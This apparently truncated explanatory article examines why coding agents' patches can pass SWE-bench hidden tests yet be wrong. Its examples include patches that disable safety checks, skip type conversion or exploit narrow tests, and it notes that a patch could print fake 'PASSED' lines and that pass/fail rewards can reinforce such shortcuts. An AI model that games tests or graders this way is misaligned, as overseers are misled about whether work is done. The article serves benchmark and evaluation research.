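# Whether passing hidden tests means a coding agent's patch is correct

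## What does it mean for a patch to pass the hidden tests?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands in a software project. Given a description of a bug, it returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines of code to delete and add. To check whether the patch solves the problem, a benchmark runs tests, which are short programs that call the project's code and compare the result with an expected one. These tests are called hidden because the agent cannot see them while it works. A patch passes if it passes every hidden test, and an agent's solve rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks on which its patch passes.

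A patch that passes the hidden tests has passed one set of test runs. It is correct only if the patched program behaves as intended on every input that matters, and a finite set of tests samples only some of those inputs. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audit 33 studies of how researchers validate patches and complain that labels such as "correct" and "resolved" often hide the difference between passing tests and being correct.

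### One task, from the issue to the verdict

The standard example of the method is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 tasks built from twelve popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task comes from an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request, and the pull request that dealt with it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, which the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge into the code.

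*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) uses the task sympy-22714 as its opening example. Sympy is a library for symbolic algebra. A user had switched off the library's automatic simplification, created a two-dimensional point with the coordinates 1 and 2, and got a crash with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary. The agent receives the text of this issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the bug was fixed. It does not receive the developers' fix or the tests that came with it.

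The bug was in a check meant to stop people from creating points with imaginary coordinates. The check takes the imaginary part of each coordinate, and when simplification is off, Python treats the result as true whatever the coordinate. A patch by an agent called CodeStory stops the crash by putting the check behind the condition `if evaluate:`, so that it no longer runs when simplification is off.

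What happens next is automatic. The program that does the scoring, the harness, works through these steps in the description by Jimenez and colleagues:

1. It resets the repository to the commit (the saved version) from just before the fix and installs it with the right versions of its dependencies.
2. It adds the withheld test files, in the form in which the developers' pull request left them.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch file is malformed the harness tries to repair it, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
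4. It runs the test files and saves everything they print.
5. It extracts from this log a status for each test and compares the statuses with a stored list of tests that have to pass.

The current scoring code, documented in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, applies the agent's patch before starting the test script, but the final comparison is the same in substance. The stored list contains two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch broke behaviour that should have stayed the same. Wang and colleagues point out that both kinds come only from the test files that the pull request changed. The rest of the project's test suite does not run.

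A task counts as "resolved" only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test on the list passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed. A patch that repairs nine of ten symptoms therefore gets the same score as an empty file, and so does a patch that fixes the bug completely but breaks one old test. The code gives the status "partial" to patches that pass some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, but these tasks don't count as resolved.

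A pass-to-pass test that the test runner skips counts as preserved, but a skipped fail-to-pass test counts as a failure. Otherwise, a patch that caused all the fail-to-pass tests to be skipped would earn a full score. The harness determines the verdict from printed output, and a patch can print "PASSED" lines of its own, as a comment in SWE-bench's code warns. The harness therefore also compares the log with the test command's exit status to help confirm that the output describes what really ran.

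CodeStory's patch passed, and the task counted as solved in its solve rate. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* describes a resolved task as one where "the patch made the required tests pass", which is what the harness establishes.

The tests are hidden from the agent during the run, but they are in public repositories. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) think it safe to assume that models have trained on these codebases, and probably on the issues too. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, the research institute that published their article, Epoch AI cuts network access when it runs the benchmark and deletes the project history from after the issue, where an agent could otherwise look up the human solution. These precautions don't affect what a model retains from training.

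### Tests written for one fix

Developers wrote the hidden tests as part of their projects' pull requests, not to grade coding agents. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. The changes to test files in each pull request became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the reference patch, which other papers call the gold, oracle or ground-truth patch.

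To check a candidate task they ran the tests once without the reference patch and once with it, and threw the task out unless at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions or classes that only came into being with the fix, since no agent could guess the names. About 2,300 tasks survived. The median task has a single fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so for a typical task the question whether the bug is gone rests on one test. (The mean is 9.1, because a few tasks have hundreds.)

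A developer who adds a test to a bug fix usually wants to show that the fix works and to get a warning if the bug returns, and one well-chosen example is often enough for that. In another sympy task, the reported bug is that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`, and the line that the pull request added to the tests checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for exactly this input. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the task as a good example, and one annotator wrote that the test would cover all possible solutions. That seems right in the sense that it is hard to imagine a correct fix failing the test. But a patch that recognised this one string, returned the expected answer and left the bug in place for every other input would also pass that line.

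Benchmark builders run the hidden tests before and after applying the reference patch, which shows that the tests can distinguish the broken program from the one the developers repaired. An agent's patch produces a third version, which the developers never saw. The before-and-after check cannot establish that the tests accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one, because it includes no incorrect patches and no correct alternatives to the reference patch.

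### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Two later benchmarks keep this method of scoring and put human review on top of it.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from the original benchmark. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people judging each one, and a single serious objection from any of the three was enough to remove a task. It matters what the developers had to judge. They rated whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would turn away valid solutions. For the opposite fault, tests that let invalid solutions through, they had no rating scale, only a free-text field for other major problems. Tests too weak to catch a wrong patch could therefore survive the screening unless an annotator happened to bring them up. (Later reviewers have found faults of several kinds in the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark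 "Flawed".)

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, in several programming languages. Its tasks are longer than those in the original SWE-bench, with reference patches that change an average of 107 lines in four files, compared with about 33 lines. Human reviewers deleted tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. They also wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where needed, the names of the classes and functions that the tests call. They derived these requirements partly from the tests, which protects an agent from failing over a detail it couldn't have known but also makes the task description emphasize what the tests check.

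### Four things "correct" can mean

People may call a patch correct by any of four standards, and a patch can meet one but fail another.

The harness measures only whether a patch passes the tests. Researchers in automated program repair, a field older than coding agents, use the more careful term "plausible" for patches that do.

*It behaves like the reference patch.* This can be partly checked by running both versions on the same inputs. A test on which the two behave differently is called a differential test. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write such tests. For sympy-22714, it wrote one that tries to create a point with the imaginary unit as a coordinate while simplification is off. With the developers' patch, sympy correctly rejects the point, but with CodeStory's patch it creates the invalid point. The developers had repaired the safety check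 so that it fires only when the imaginary part is definitely not zero, while the agent had switched the check off.

In this case, the difference in behavior shows that the patch is wrong, since no reading of the issue asks for imaginary coordinates to become legal. Often a difference doesn't prove an error, because two patches may return different outputs that are both permissible, or differ on an input that the issue doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to distinguish "behaves differently" from "is wrong". Comparing the text of the patches is even less useful. In one study that they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from what the developers had written. The reference patch can also contain a bug, which a patch that faithfully imitates it will share.

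*It meets the requirement in the issue.* A correct patch in this sense does what the issue requires, on all relevant inputs, without breaking other behaviour. This is the plain meaning of "correct patch" and what most people would want a solve rate to count. It is the hardest standard to apply mechanically, because the requirement exists only as a few paragraphs by a user who may not have thought about the edge cases. For 38.3% of the tasks that OpenAI had screened, at least one of the three annotators found the issue seriously underspecified. That count is deliberately strict, but it suggests that reasonable people could disagree about what a correct patch must do for a fair number of tasks.

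*The patch is fit to merge.* Besides behaviour, maintainers care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with tests and documentation, and whether they want to maintain it for years. A patch for sympy-22714 that repaired the safety check by pasting a second copy of it into the file might behave correctly on every input, but a maintainer could still send it back.

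### The verdict set against the truth

With "correct" in the third sense, meeting the requirement, every patch that an agent submits falls into one of four cells.

| | Patch is correct | Patch is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden tests pass** | true pass (*a*) | false pass (*b*) |
| **Hidden tests fail** | false rejection (*c*) | true rejection (*d*) |

A false pass is an incorrect patch that the tests accept, such as CodeStory's. A false rejection is a correct patch that the tests reject. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench, in which a user of the library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` parameter. The hidden test passes only if the patched code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. A patch that only made the parameter work would fail the test, even though it would fix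 the reported problem.

If each letter stands for a number of patches and there is one patch for each of *N* tasks, the published solve rate is (*a* + *b*)/*N*, while the share of patches that are correct is (*a* + *c*)/*N*. The solve rate is therefore off by (*b* − *c*)/*N*. Incorrect patches that pass raise it and correct patches that fail lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel in the total, though each of those patches is still misjudged.

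The letters also help avoid confusion when comparing studies. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks and *a* = 270, *b* = 30, *c* = 20 and *d* = 180. Its solve rate is 60% and its true rate is 58%. False passes make up 10% of the passing patches (30 of 300), 6% of all tasks (30 of 500) and 14% of the incorrect patches (30 of 210). All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Wu and colleagues decline to pool error rates across studies partly for this reason.

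The harness reports only whether a patch passes the hidden tests. Judging whether the patch is correct requires other evidence, such as further tests, a comparison with the reference patch or a careful reading of the code, and each of these can also give the wrong answer. If the issue is vague, there may be no fact that settles whether a patch is correct, and Wu and colleagues recommend recording such cases as uncertain instead of forcing them into "correct" or "incorrect".

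### Three uses of the verdict

The most visible use of the verdict is scoring. Developers of models and agents publish solve rates, and readers compare them. A wrong verdict makes an agent's solve rate too high or too low, and errors that affect some agents more than others can also change their ranking.

The verdict is also used as a training label. Brand and Denain note that some setups have an agent attempt the same task many times and submit only the attempt that looks best. The hidden tests are not available when that attempt is chosen. One solution is a learned verifier, a model trained to predict from a patch, or from the log of the agent's work, whether the patch will pass. It learns from earlier patches that test runs marked right or wrong, so false passes and false rejections become wrong labels in its training data, known as label noise.

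Finally, the verdict can act as a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tasks in the style of SWE-bench suit this well because a machine can score them, and Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that used them for training as well as evaluation. In the simplest arrangement, a passing patch earns 1 and any other patch earns 0. CodeStory's patch would earn 1, and the resulting training step would make the agent slightly more likely to remove an error message by disabling the check that raised it.

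## Why can a wrong patch pass every hidden test?

CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 switched off a safety check and still passed. No test that ran can have tried to create a point with imaginary coordinates while simplification was off, because the patch would have failed it. A test catches a faulty patch only if it runs the faulty code on an input that triggers the fault and has an assertion (a line that compares a result with the expected one) that covers the incorrect part of the result. The harness also has to run that test and parse its failure correctly from the log.

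*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) says that a benchmark has outcome validity if a positive result means the agent completed the task. Benchmarks fall short of this when wrong patches pass their tests, and the paper gives SWE-bench Verified as an example.

### Code that no test runs

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of tests that come from pull requests. One is the coverage gap, where the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects.

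Python looks up a name only when it runs the code that uses it, so an undefined name can go undetected. In sympy-20801, CodeStory's patch tries to catch a `SympifyError`, but that name isn't defined at that point in the program. This causes an error only if an exception is raised there. Wang and colleagues found that the tests never reached this branch, so the patch passed. A user who triggered an exception there would get a second error, about the undefined name, from the code meant to handle the first.

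The gap can also be in code that the agent should have changed but didn't. In sympy-12489, programmers who subclassed `Permutation` kept getting ordinary permutations back, because the internal function `_af_new` always built the ordinary kind. The agent Bloop repaired part of the main constructor but left `_af_new` unchanged. The hidden tests created permutations in the common ways and never used a subclass in a way that went through `_af_new`. Tests could run 100% of the lines Bloop changed and still miss the fault, because it is in lines Bloop didn't change.

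### Tests that run the code but check too little

The other weakness is the semantic blind spot, where the tests do run the code but still pass when its behaviour is only superficially correct.

The main example in *SWE-ABS* is django-10973, from the web framework Django. The original request, Daniel Bowring's ticket *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, concerns the way Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database. Bowring wanted Django to pass the password in an environment variable, which is a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. The developers and one of the agents wrote almost the same code:

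```python
# Developers' patch
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The difference is `str()`, which converts a value to text. Python's `subprocess.run`, the function that starts the other program, accepts only text in environment variables. With the password `'secret'` both versions work. If somebody has entered the password as the number 123456, the developers' version converts it, while the agent's version passes on a number and the call fails. Reduced to its core, the hidden test is:

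```python
args, pgpassword = run({'password': 'secret'})
assert pgpassword == 'secret'
```

Every password in the original test is a string, so 25 patches that leave out the conversion passed. One of them came from TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, the top entry on the leaderboard when Yu, Cao and colleagues collected their data at the end of 2025.

Another weakness is that Django's test file replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in that only records the password and starts no program. Developers do this so that the test can run without a database, but the stand-in accepts any value, while the real function would have rejected a number. A new test with a numeric password therefore has to check that the recorded value is the text `'123456'`.

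The 25 patches clearly differ from the reference patch, but they may not be wrong. Bowring's description doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings, so by the standard of the issue, the patches are wrong only if a number is a legitimate password setting. Yu, Cao and colleagues assume that it is, but a reviewer could reasonably answer that users should put their passwords in quotation marks.

Sympy-22714 leaves less room for argument. Reduced to what they do with a single numeric coordinate `a`, the two repairs of the check look like this:

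```python
# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate:
    if im(a):
        raise ValueError(...)

# Developers' patch
if im(a).is_zero is False:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The function `im` takes the imaginary part of a number. With simplification off, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression instead of becoming 0, so Python treats it as true. Sympy's check for whether an expression is zero can return yes, no or unknown, and the developers' version raises the error only when the check returns no.

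Both patches give the same result for the point in the bug report. They differ on the call in PatchDiff's differential test, `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. Wang and colleagues count CodeStory's patch as a regression because it does what the user asked but breaks a protection that worked before. Pass-to-pass tests can catch a regression only if a developer has already written a test for the affected behaviour.

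A test can also miss a bug because its data is too uniform. In seaborn-3010, from a library for statistical charts, a function that fits a curve to data must handle missing values in the inputs `x` and `y`. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as *SWE-ABS*, reports that the original test covers only data in which both inputs have missing values. IBM's agent SWE-1.0 removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. This patch passes the test but fails when only `x` has missing values. It could also produce a wrong result without raising an error. If `x` and `y` each lacked one value, but in different rows, the lengths would match and the function would pair values from different rows.

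### Why coverage is not enough

Coverage, the share of code lines that the tests execute, is the obvious way to look for weak tests. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders use objective measures such as coverage alongside checking the tests by hand. Coverage would reveal the branch in sympy-20801 that no test reaches, but it only shows whether a line ran.

Suppose that someone deleted the assertion from the Django test and kept only the call:

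```python
run({'password': 'secret'})
```

Coverage would be the same because the same lines run, but a patch that put the user name into the password variable would now pass.

Adding the assertion back helps only for the inputs that the test uses. Zhu and colleagues mention the function relu from a benchmark for numerical code. It returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A program that returns zero for everything would pass a million tests with random negative inputs, even if those tests execute every line and check every result.

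The CodeStory patch has the same kind of fault. One test could create an ordinary point with simplification off, and another could create a point with an imaginary coordinate with simplification on. Together they would run both the new condition and the check inside it, and both tests would pass. The fault appears only when the same call has an imaginary coordinate and simplification off.

In an experiment in *SWE-ABS*, a language model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed the tests. One was for astropy-14365, where a file reader in an astronomy library has to recognise "NO" as a missing value regardless of capitals. The developers wrote `v.upper() == "NO"`. The wrong patch used `v == "NO" or v == "no"`, which misses "No". The existing tests contain only "NO" and "no", so they run the faulty line and get the right answer each time.

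Yu, Cao and colleagues also measured how much coverage contributes. They counted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for which new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed before. A first batch of generated tests rejected such a patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests aimed at lines the first batch had missed raised the count to 198, and adding tests aimed at the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. This comparison slightly understates the contribution of coverage, because the first batch already ran much of the relevant code and left fewer errors for the tests of missed lines to find. It still suggests that many of the remaining errors were in code that the tests already ran.

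### Tests that the harness leaves out

Sometimes the project already has a test that would catch the error, but the harness doesn't run it because the developers' pull request didn't change the file that contains it.

The task in django-13279 is to make Django store session data (what a website remembers about a visitor between pages) in an older format when a certain setting is active. CodeStory's patch passed the hidden tests, but it writes data that is incompatible with `_legacy_decode`, Django's existing function for reading the older format. Wang and colleagues found the error by running one of the developers' own tests, which involves `_legacy_decode` and is in a file that the harness skips.

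The selection makes sense for the developers' own fix, because the test files they edited are usually those closest to the code they changed. An agent may solve the same issue in a different part of the program, and the tests for that part may be in another file. Wang and colleagues ran all the test files on the passing patches from three agents and found that an average of 7.8% broke something.

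This weakness is easier to fix than a blind spot, since nobody has to write a new test. But running all of a project's tests adds some noise. Some tests check coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line, and some are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random. Wang and colleagues set aside patches that broke only conventions, and they ran the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch to exclude the flaky ones.

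### Errors in reading the log

A test can also run and fail without affecting the verdict. The harness reads the log with a separate parser for each project, a short program that searches the text for set patterns. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that these parsers often misread results that span more than one line.

In django-13710, the log shows the test name, `test_immutable_content_type`, on one line and the developers' description, "Regression for #9362", on the next, followed by "... ok". The parser takes whatever precedes "... ok" as the name, so the benchmark lists "Regression for #9362" as a pass-to-pass test. In django-15278, the parser misread 55 pass-to-pass tests and recorded one as "Tests altering of the primary key."

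A garbled test name is harmless if the parser garbles it the same way when it reads the log for the agent's patch. But the parser can also lose results. It keeps one status per name, so if two tests share a description, a pass for one can overwrite a failure of the other. And if the parser misses a test when the benchmark builders draw up the list of required tests, a patch can break that test and still pass. With a corrected parser and corrected lists, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly counted as passing. More or better tests would not prevent this kind of error, because their results go through the same parser.

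### What kinds of error get through

Two *SWE-ABS* authors independently classified the same 100 wrong patches by hand, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Kind of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 47 | django-16527: a button requires two permissions where one should be enough |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | sympy-12489: the patch repairs the main constructor but not the internal function |
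| Type mismatch | 7 | django-10973: the password stays a number |
| Boundary violation | 6 | sphinx-8265: the patch prints `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python |
| Off-by-one error | 1 | pylint-7277: the patch looks one place too far along a list |
| Other | 4 | |

The example of a logic error involves the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages, which copies a record. Since copying creates a record, Django should show the button to users with permission to add records, but it was checking for permission to change them. The agent, Moatless Tools with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a patch that required both permissions. No hidden test covered a user who may add records but not change them, the only case where the agent's rule is wrong.

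The exact shares deserve some caution. The same authors' ICML 2026 slides list 46% logic errors, 29% incomplete fixes, 13% type mismatches and 12% boundary violations, which now include off-by-one errors. The slides also give a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 1 means two raters agree perfectly and 0 means they agree only as much as chance would produce. The raters therefore agreed fairly well but far from always. Some disagreement is unsurprising because wrong logic is hard to distinguish from an unfinished repair, and the seaborn patch could be either. Both versions put logic errors first and incomplete fixes second.

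How the 100 patches were chosen matters more. They were sampled from patches that passed the original tests but failed the study's new ones. The table therefore covers only errors that the new tests can detect, and it doesn't show what share of all passing patches are wrong.

All 100 patches in the sample had passed the original tests, which had already filtered out most patches with cruder mistakes, such as those that crash on the first ordinary input. Type mismatches, boundary violations and off-by-one errors make up only 14% in the paper's version. Yu, Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that modern language models have largely solved surface-level correctness, which is more than the sample supports.

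## What did earlier research on program repair and code generation find?

Researchers found incorrect patches that passed all the tests years before coding agents existed. Early automated program repair tools took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed, and tried changes until every test passed. They used no language model and no bug report. GenProg, the best known of them, deleted statements or copied code from elsewhere in the same program, kept the variants that passed the most tests, and recombined them. The tests were not hidden, since GenProg used them to guide its search, and its developers counted a bug as repaired whenever a variant passed them all.

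### GenProg's 55 repaired bugs

GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on the published patches, compared the output with the correct output, and then read every patch that passed (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015). They did the same for two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

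| Tool | Bugs reported as repaired | Patches examined | Patches that really pass | Correct patches | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 didn't pass the tests, but the harness mistakenly accepted them. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, not that the image was correct. For the programming language php, the harness used the patched php interpreter to run the script that judged the patch. It also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch could pass by breaking the interpreter.

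The other 110 patches did pass, but 105 of them were wrong. Of the 110, 104 amounted to deleting code. Often only one test used the faulty feature, and removing the code that this test ran was enough to make it pass. One libtiff bug was an integer overflow check that fired when it shouldn't have. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run their own code. CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 is the same kind of repair.

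Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how well deletion alone would work. The tool can only remove code, force a condition to be true or false, or make a function return early. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

The team wrote a test for each incorrect patch they analysed to expose its fault, so anyone can check their verdicts. This matters because two members, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing competing repair tools, which might have led them to judge harshly.

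They then corrected the harness, added these tests and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. When they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger tests blocked the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones, perhaps because it could not generate them. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could generate only three of those patches.

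*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found a similar result on 224 Java bugs. Adding automatically generated tests to the search often changed the resulting patch, but was not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. One difficulty, as Wu and colleagues explain, is that a test generator that takes its expected results from the buggy program can record the bug as correct behavior, and the tests then fail a correct patch.

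### A second set of tests

Qi and colleagues wrote their exposing tests after seeing the patches. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, fixed two sets of tests in advance, one for the repair tool to use and one to evaluate the result. This needs programs small enough to test thoroughly, so they used 998 faulty student versions of six C programs from a beginners' programming course. The instructor's model solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment. The tool KLEE, with some help by hand, produced the other, which covers every branch of the model solution.

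GenProg and RSRepair (which Smith and colleagues call by its older name, TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to repair programs. Each tool found a patch that passed these tests for well over half of the programs it attempted, but the median patch from each tool passed only 75.0% of the KLEE tests. Patches did better on the KLEE tests when the tool had used more of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most tests before repair, both tools tended to break more of its behaviour than they fixed.

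Repair researchers call a patch like this "overfitting": it passes the tests that guided the repair but doesn't generalise beyond them. One of the student programs returns the median of three numbers. It passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six KLEE tests, and GenProg, working this time from the KLEE tests, repaired it by adding in effect these lines:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
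```

Only one of the six KLEE tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median, so the patched program now passes all six. But for (6, 2, 8) it returns 8, where the student's faulty program correctly returned 6. It now fails two of the instructor's tests instead of one, so the repair made the program worse.

The students had faced much the same task. The course's grading system showed them how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what the tests were. Their final submissions also failed some of the KLEE tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools. Human-written code therefore needs checking too. But the students were novices working on homework, so the result is weak evidence about experienced maintainers who know their project.

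### Why a larger search can find fewer repairs

If GenProg failed because it couldn't build the correct patch, the natural remedy is a tool that can build more kinds of patches. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, tested this idea with their own tools, SPR and Prophet. They used GenProg's benchmark but left out 36 of its 105 cases because these turned out to be deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs.

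Correct patches were very rare. For 45 of the remaining 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained one, and for 15 of the other 24, no search space contained more than one. There were typically hundreds to a thousand wrong patches that passed the tests for every correct one. The ratio was only in the tens for php, which had 8,471 tests, about ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark.

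SPR and Prophet try candidates in order, and what counts is the first one that passes. A larger search space brings in more correct patches, but it also brings in more wrong ones that can come first and more candidates to test before the time runs out. Adding up Long and Rinard's results for Prophet gives:

| | Standard search | Largest search |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the search space | 19 | 24 |
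| Prophet finds the correct patch first | 15 | 6 |
| Prophet finds a wrong passing patch first | 4 | 11 |
| Prophet finds no passing patch in 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The larger space put correct patches for five more bugs within reach, and Prophet repaired nine fewer.

Prophet got its results on the standard search by using past human patches as well as the tests. It learns from those patches what a correct one tends to look like and tries the likelier candidates first. If a developer reviews up to ten passing patches for each bug, Prophet's order leads to correct patches for five bugs outside php, compared with about two for a random order. For php, the figures are 11 and about ten. Php's strong tests left fewer wrong patches to sort out, so the order hardly mattered.

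### How reliable are the verdicts?

Long and Rinard could easily tell which patches were correct, because all the correct ones were small and matched the developers' fixes. Patches are not always this easy to judge, and in most of this literature the people who built a repair tool also judged its patches.

*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) reports a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-generated patches. Five developers labelled each patch as correct, incorrect or unknown. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%), calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. A majority agreed on 187 patches, but for more than a third of the patches at least one developer disagreed with the majority. None of the developers maintained the projects, so even their unanimous labels are outside opinions about what the program should do.

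Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, checked the human labels automatically. They collected 638 patches that 14 repair tools had produced for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of these patches as overfitting and 257 as correct. Ye and colleagues ran two test generators on the program with the developers' patch applied. The generators call the program with random inputs and turn the behaviour they record into tests. If a tool's patch fails any of these tests, it behaves differently from the developers' patch, and the method classes it as overfitting.

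The tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting (72%) and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 were wrong patches that their own authors had labelled correct. The other six were false alarms. Three came from an optimisation or imperfection in the developers' patch, and three from inputs the program was never meant to handle.

If this method flagged a patch, that was therefore good evidence that the patch was wrong. Passing was much weaker evidence that a patch was right, because the method missed 107 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting. The detection rate also depends on the tool. An older one, DiffTGen, caught 143 of the same 381. DiffTGen compares only output values, whereas Ye and colleagues also count a difference when one version crashes and the other doesn't. They also gave their generator more time, and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody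 has measured how much each change contributed.

One patch in the collection shows how inconsistent the human labels were. Three repair tools had produced the same patch for a bug called Chart-3. The first tool's researchers labelled it correct, the second's labelled it overfitting, and the third's labelled it unknown. The independent developers in the 2018 study judged it overfitting. Ye and colleagues then discussed it by email with the second and third tools' researchers, who eventually agreed that it was correct.

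### Hidden tests for single functions

Many wrong patches from program repair tools passed the tests used to judge them. The tools had searched for patches that would pass those same tests, which may be part of the reason. But language models that write code from a description also produced wrong code that passed its tests, without any such search.

The usual benchmark for code generation models was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the function it writes counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system for strengthening such tests. A language model proposes inputs, and a program makes many small changes to them to produce more. Written conditions filter out inputs that the function need not accept, and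 a reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

The strengthened benchmark, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which still uses it. Scores on these benchmarks are usually given as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and six pass, its pass@1 on that problem is 60%. If two of those six fail the added tests, it drops to 40%. Because the attempts stay the same, adding tests can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

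The EvalPlus paper reports that, across a wide range of models, HumanEval+ caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. A reduced version with one forty-seventh as many tests was similarly effective, so a few well-chosen inputs were enough to catch most of the wrong code.

### What carries over to coding agents

The percentages of wrong patches found for earlier repair tools don't carry over to coding agents. Only 5 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were correct, but GenProg's only information about a bug was which tests failed. A coding agent is given a description of the problem and never sees the hidden tests, so there is no reason to expect the same share of its patches to be wrong. That share has to be measured by inspecting agents' patches closely. Even among repair tools, results from one set of patches did not hold well for another. Wu and colleagues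 cite a study of 1,988 passing patches from the tool PraPR, only 83 of them correct, on which several methods for spotting wrong patches did worse than they had on earlier collections.

Long and Rinard's explanation of why a larger search can backfire applies to agents when, as is common, an agent makes many attempts at a task and one patch is chosen using tests. Each further attempt could produce a correct patch, but it could also produce a wrong one that passes the tests. How often a wrong patch is chosen depends on the tests and on whatever else guides the choice, as it did for Prophet.

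Of the problems found in earlier research, mistakes in the test harness apply most directly to coding agents. The log parsers that misread SWE-bench results have the same kind of flaw as the earlier libtiff scripts that checked only the exit code.

EvalPlus is harder to apply to patches for real projects. A HumanEval problem is one self-contained function, and someone can specify which inputs it must accept. A patch to a real project may change several files and depend on stored data or other programs, and people who report issues seldom specify which inputs are valid, as with the numeric password in django-10973.

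## What do closer inspections of passing patches find?

Two teams inspected coding agents' passing patches on SWE-bench in detail. One mainly read the patches alongside the developers' fixes. The other, Wang and colleagues, also ran both versions and compared their behavior using PatchDiff, the tool that exposed CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714.

### Reading 251 passing patches

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. At the time, this pairing had the highest solve rate of any open-source entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard, at 12.47% (286 of 2,294 tasks). The team kept the 251 patches whose test logs confirmed that every test had passed.

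According to Aleithan's master's thesis (2025) on the same project, three developers who knew Python independently read the issue and compared each patch with the reference patch, then settled disagreements by discussion. They blamed weak tests for three kinds of patch: incorrect fixes, incomplete fixes that took the right approach but left out something important, and patches that changed different files or functions from the reference patch.

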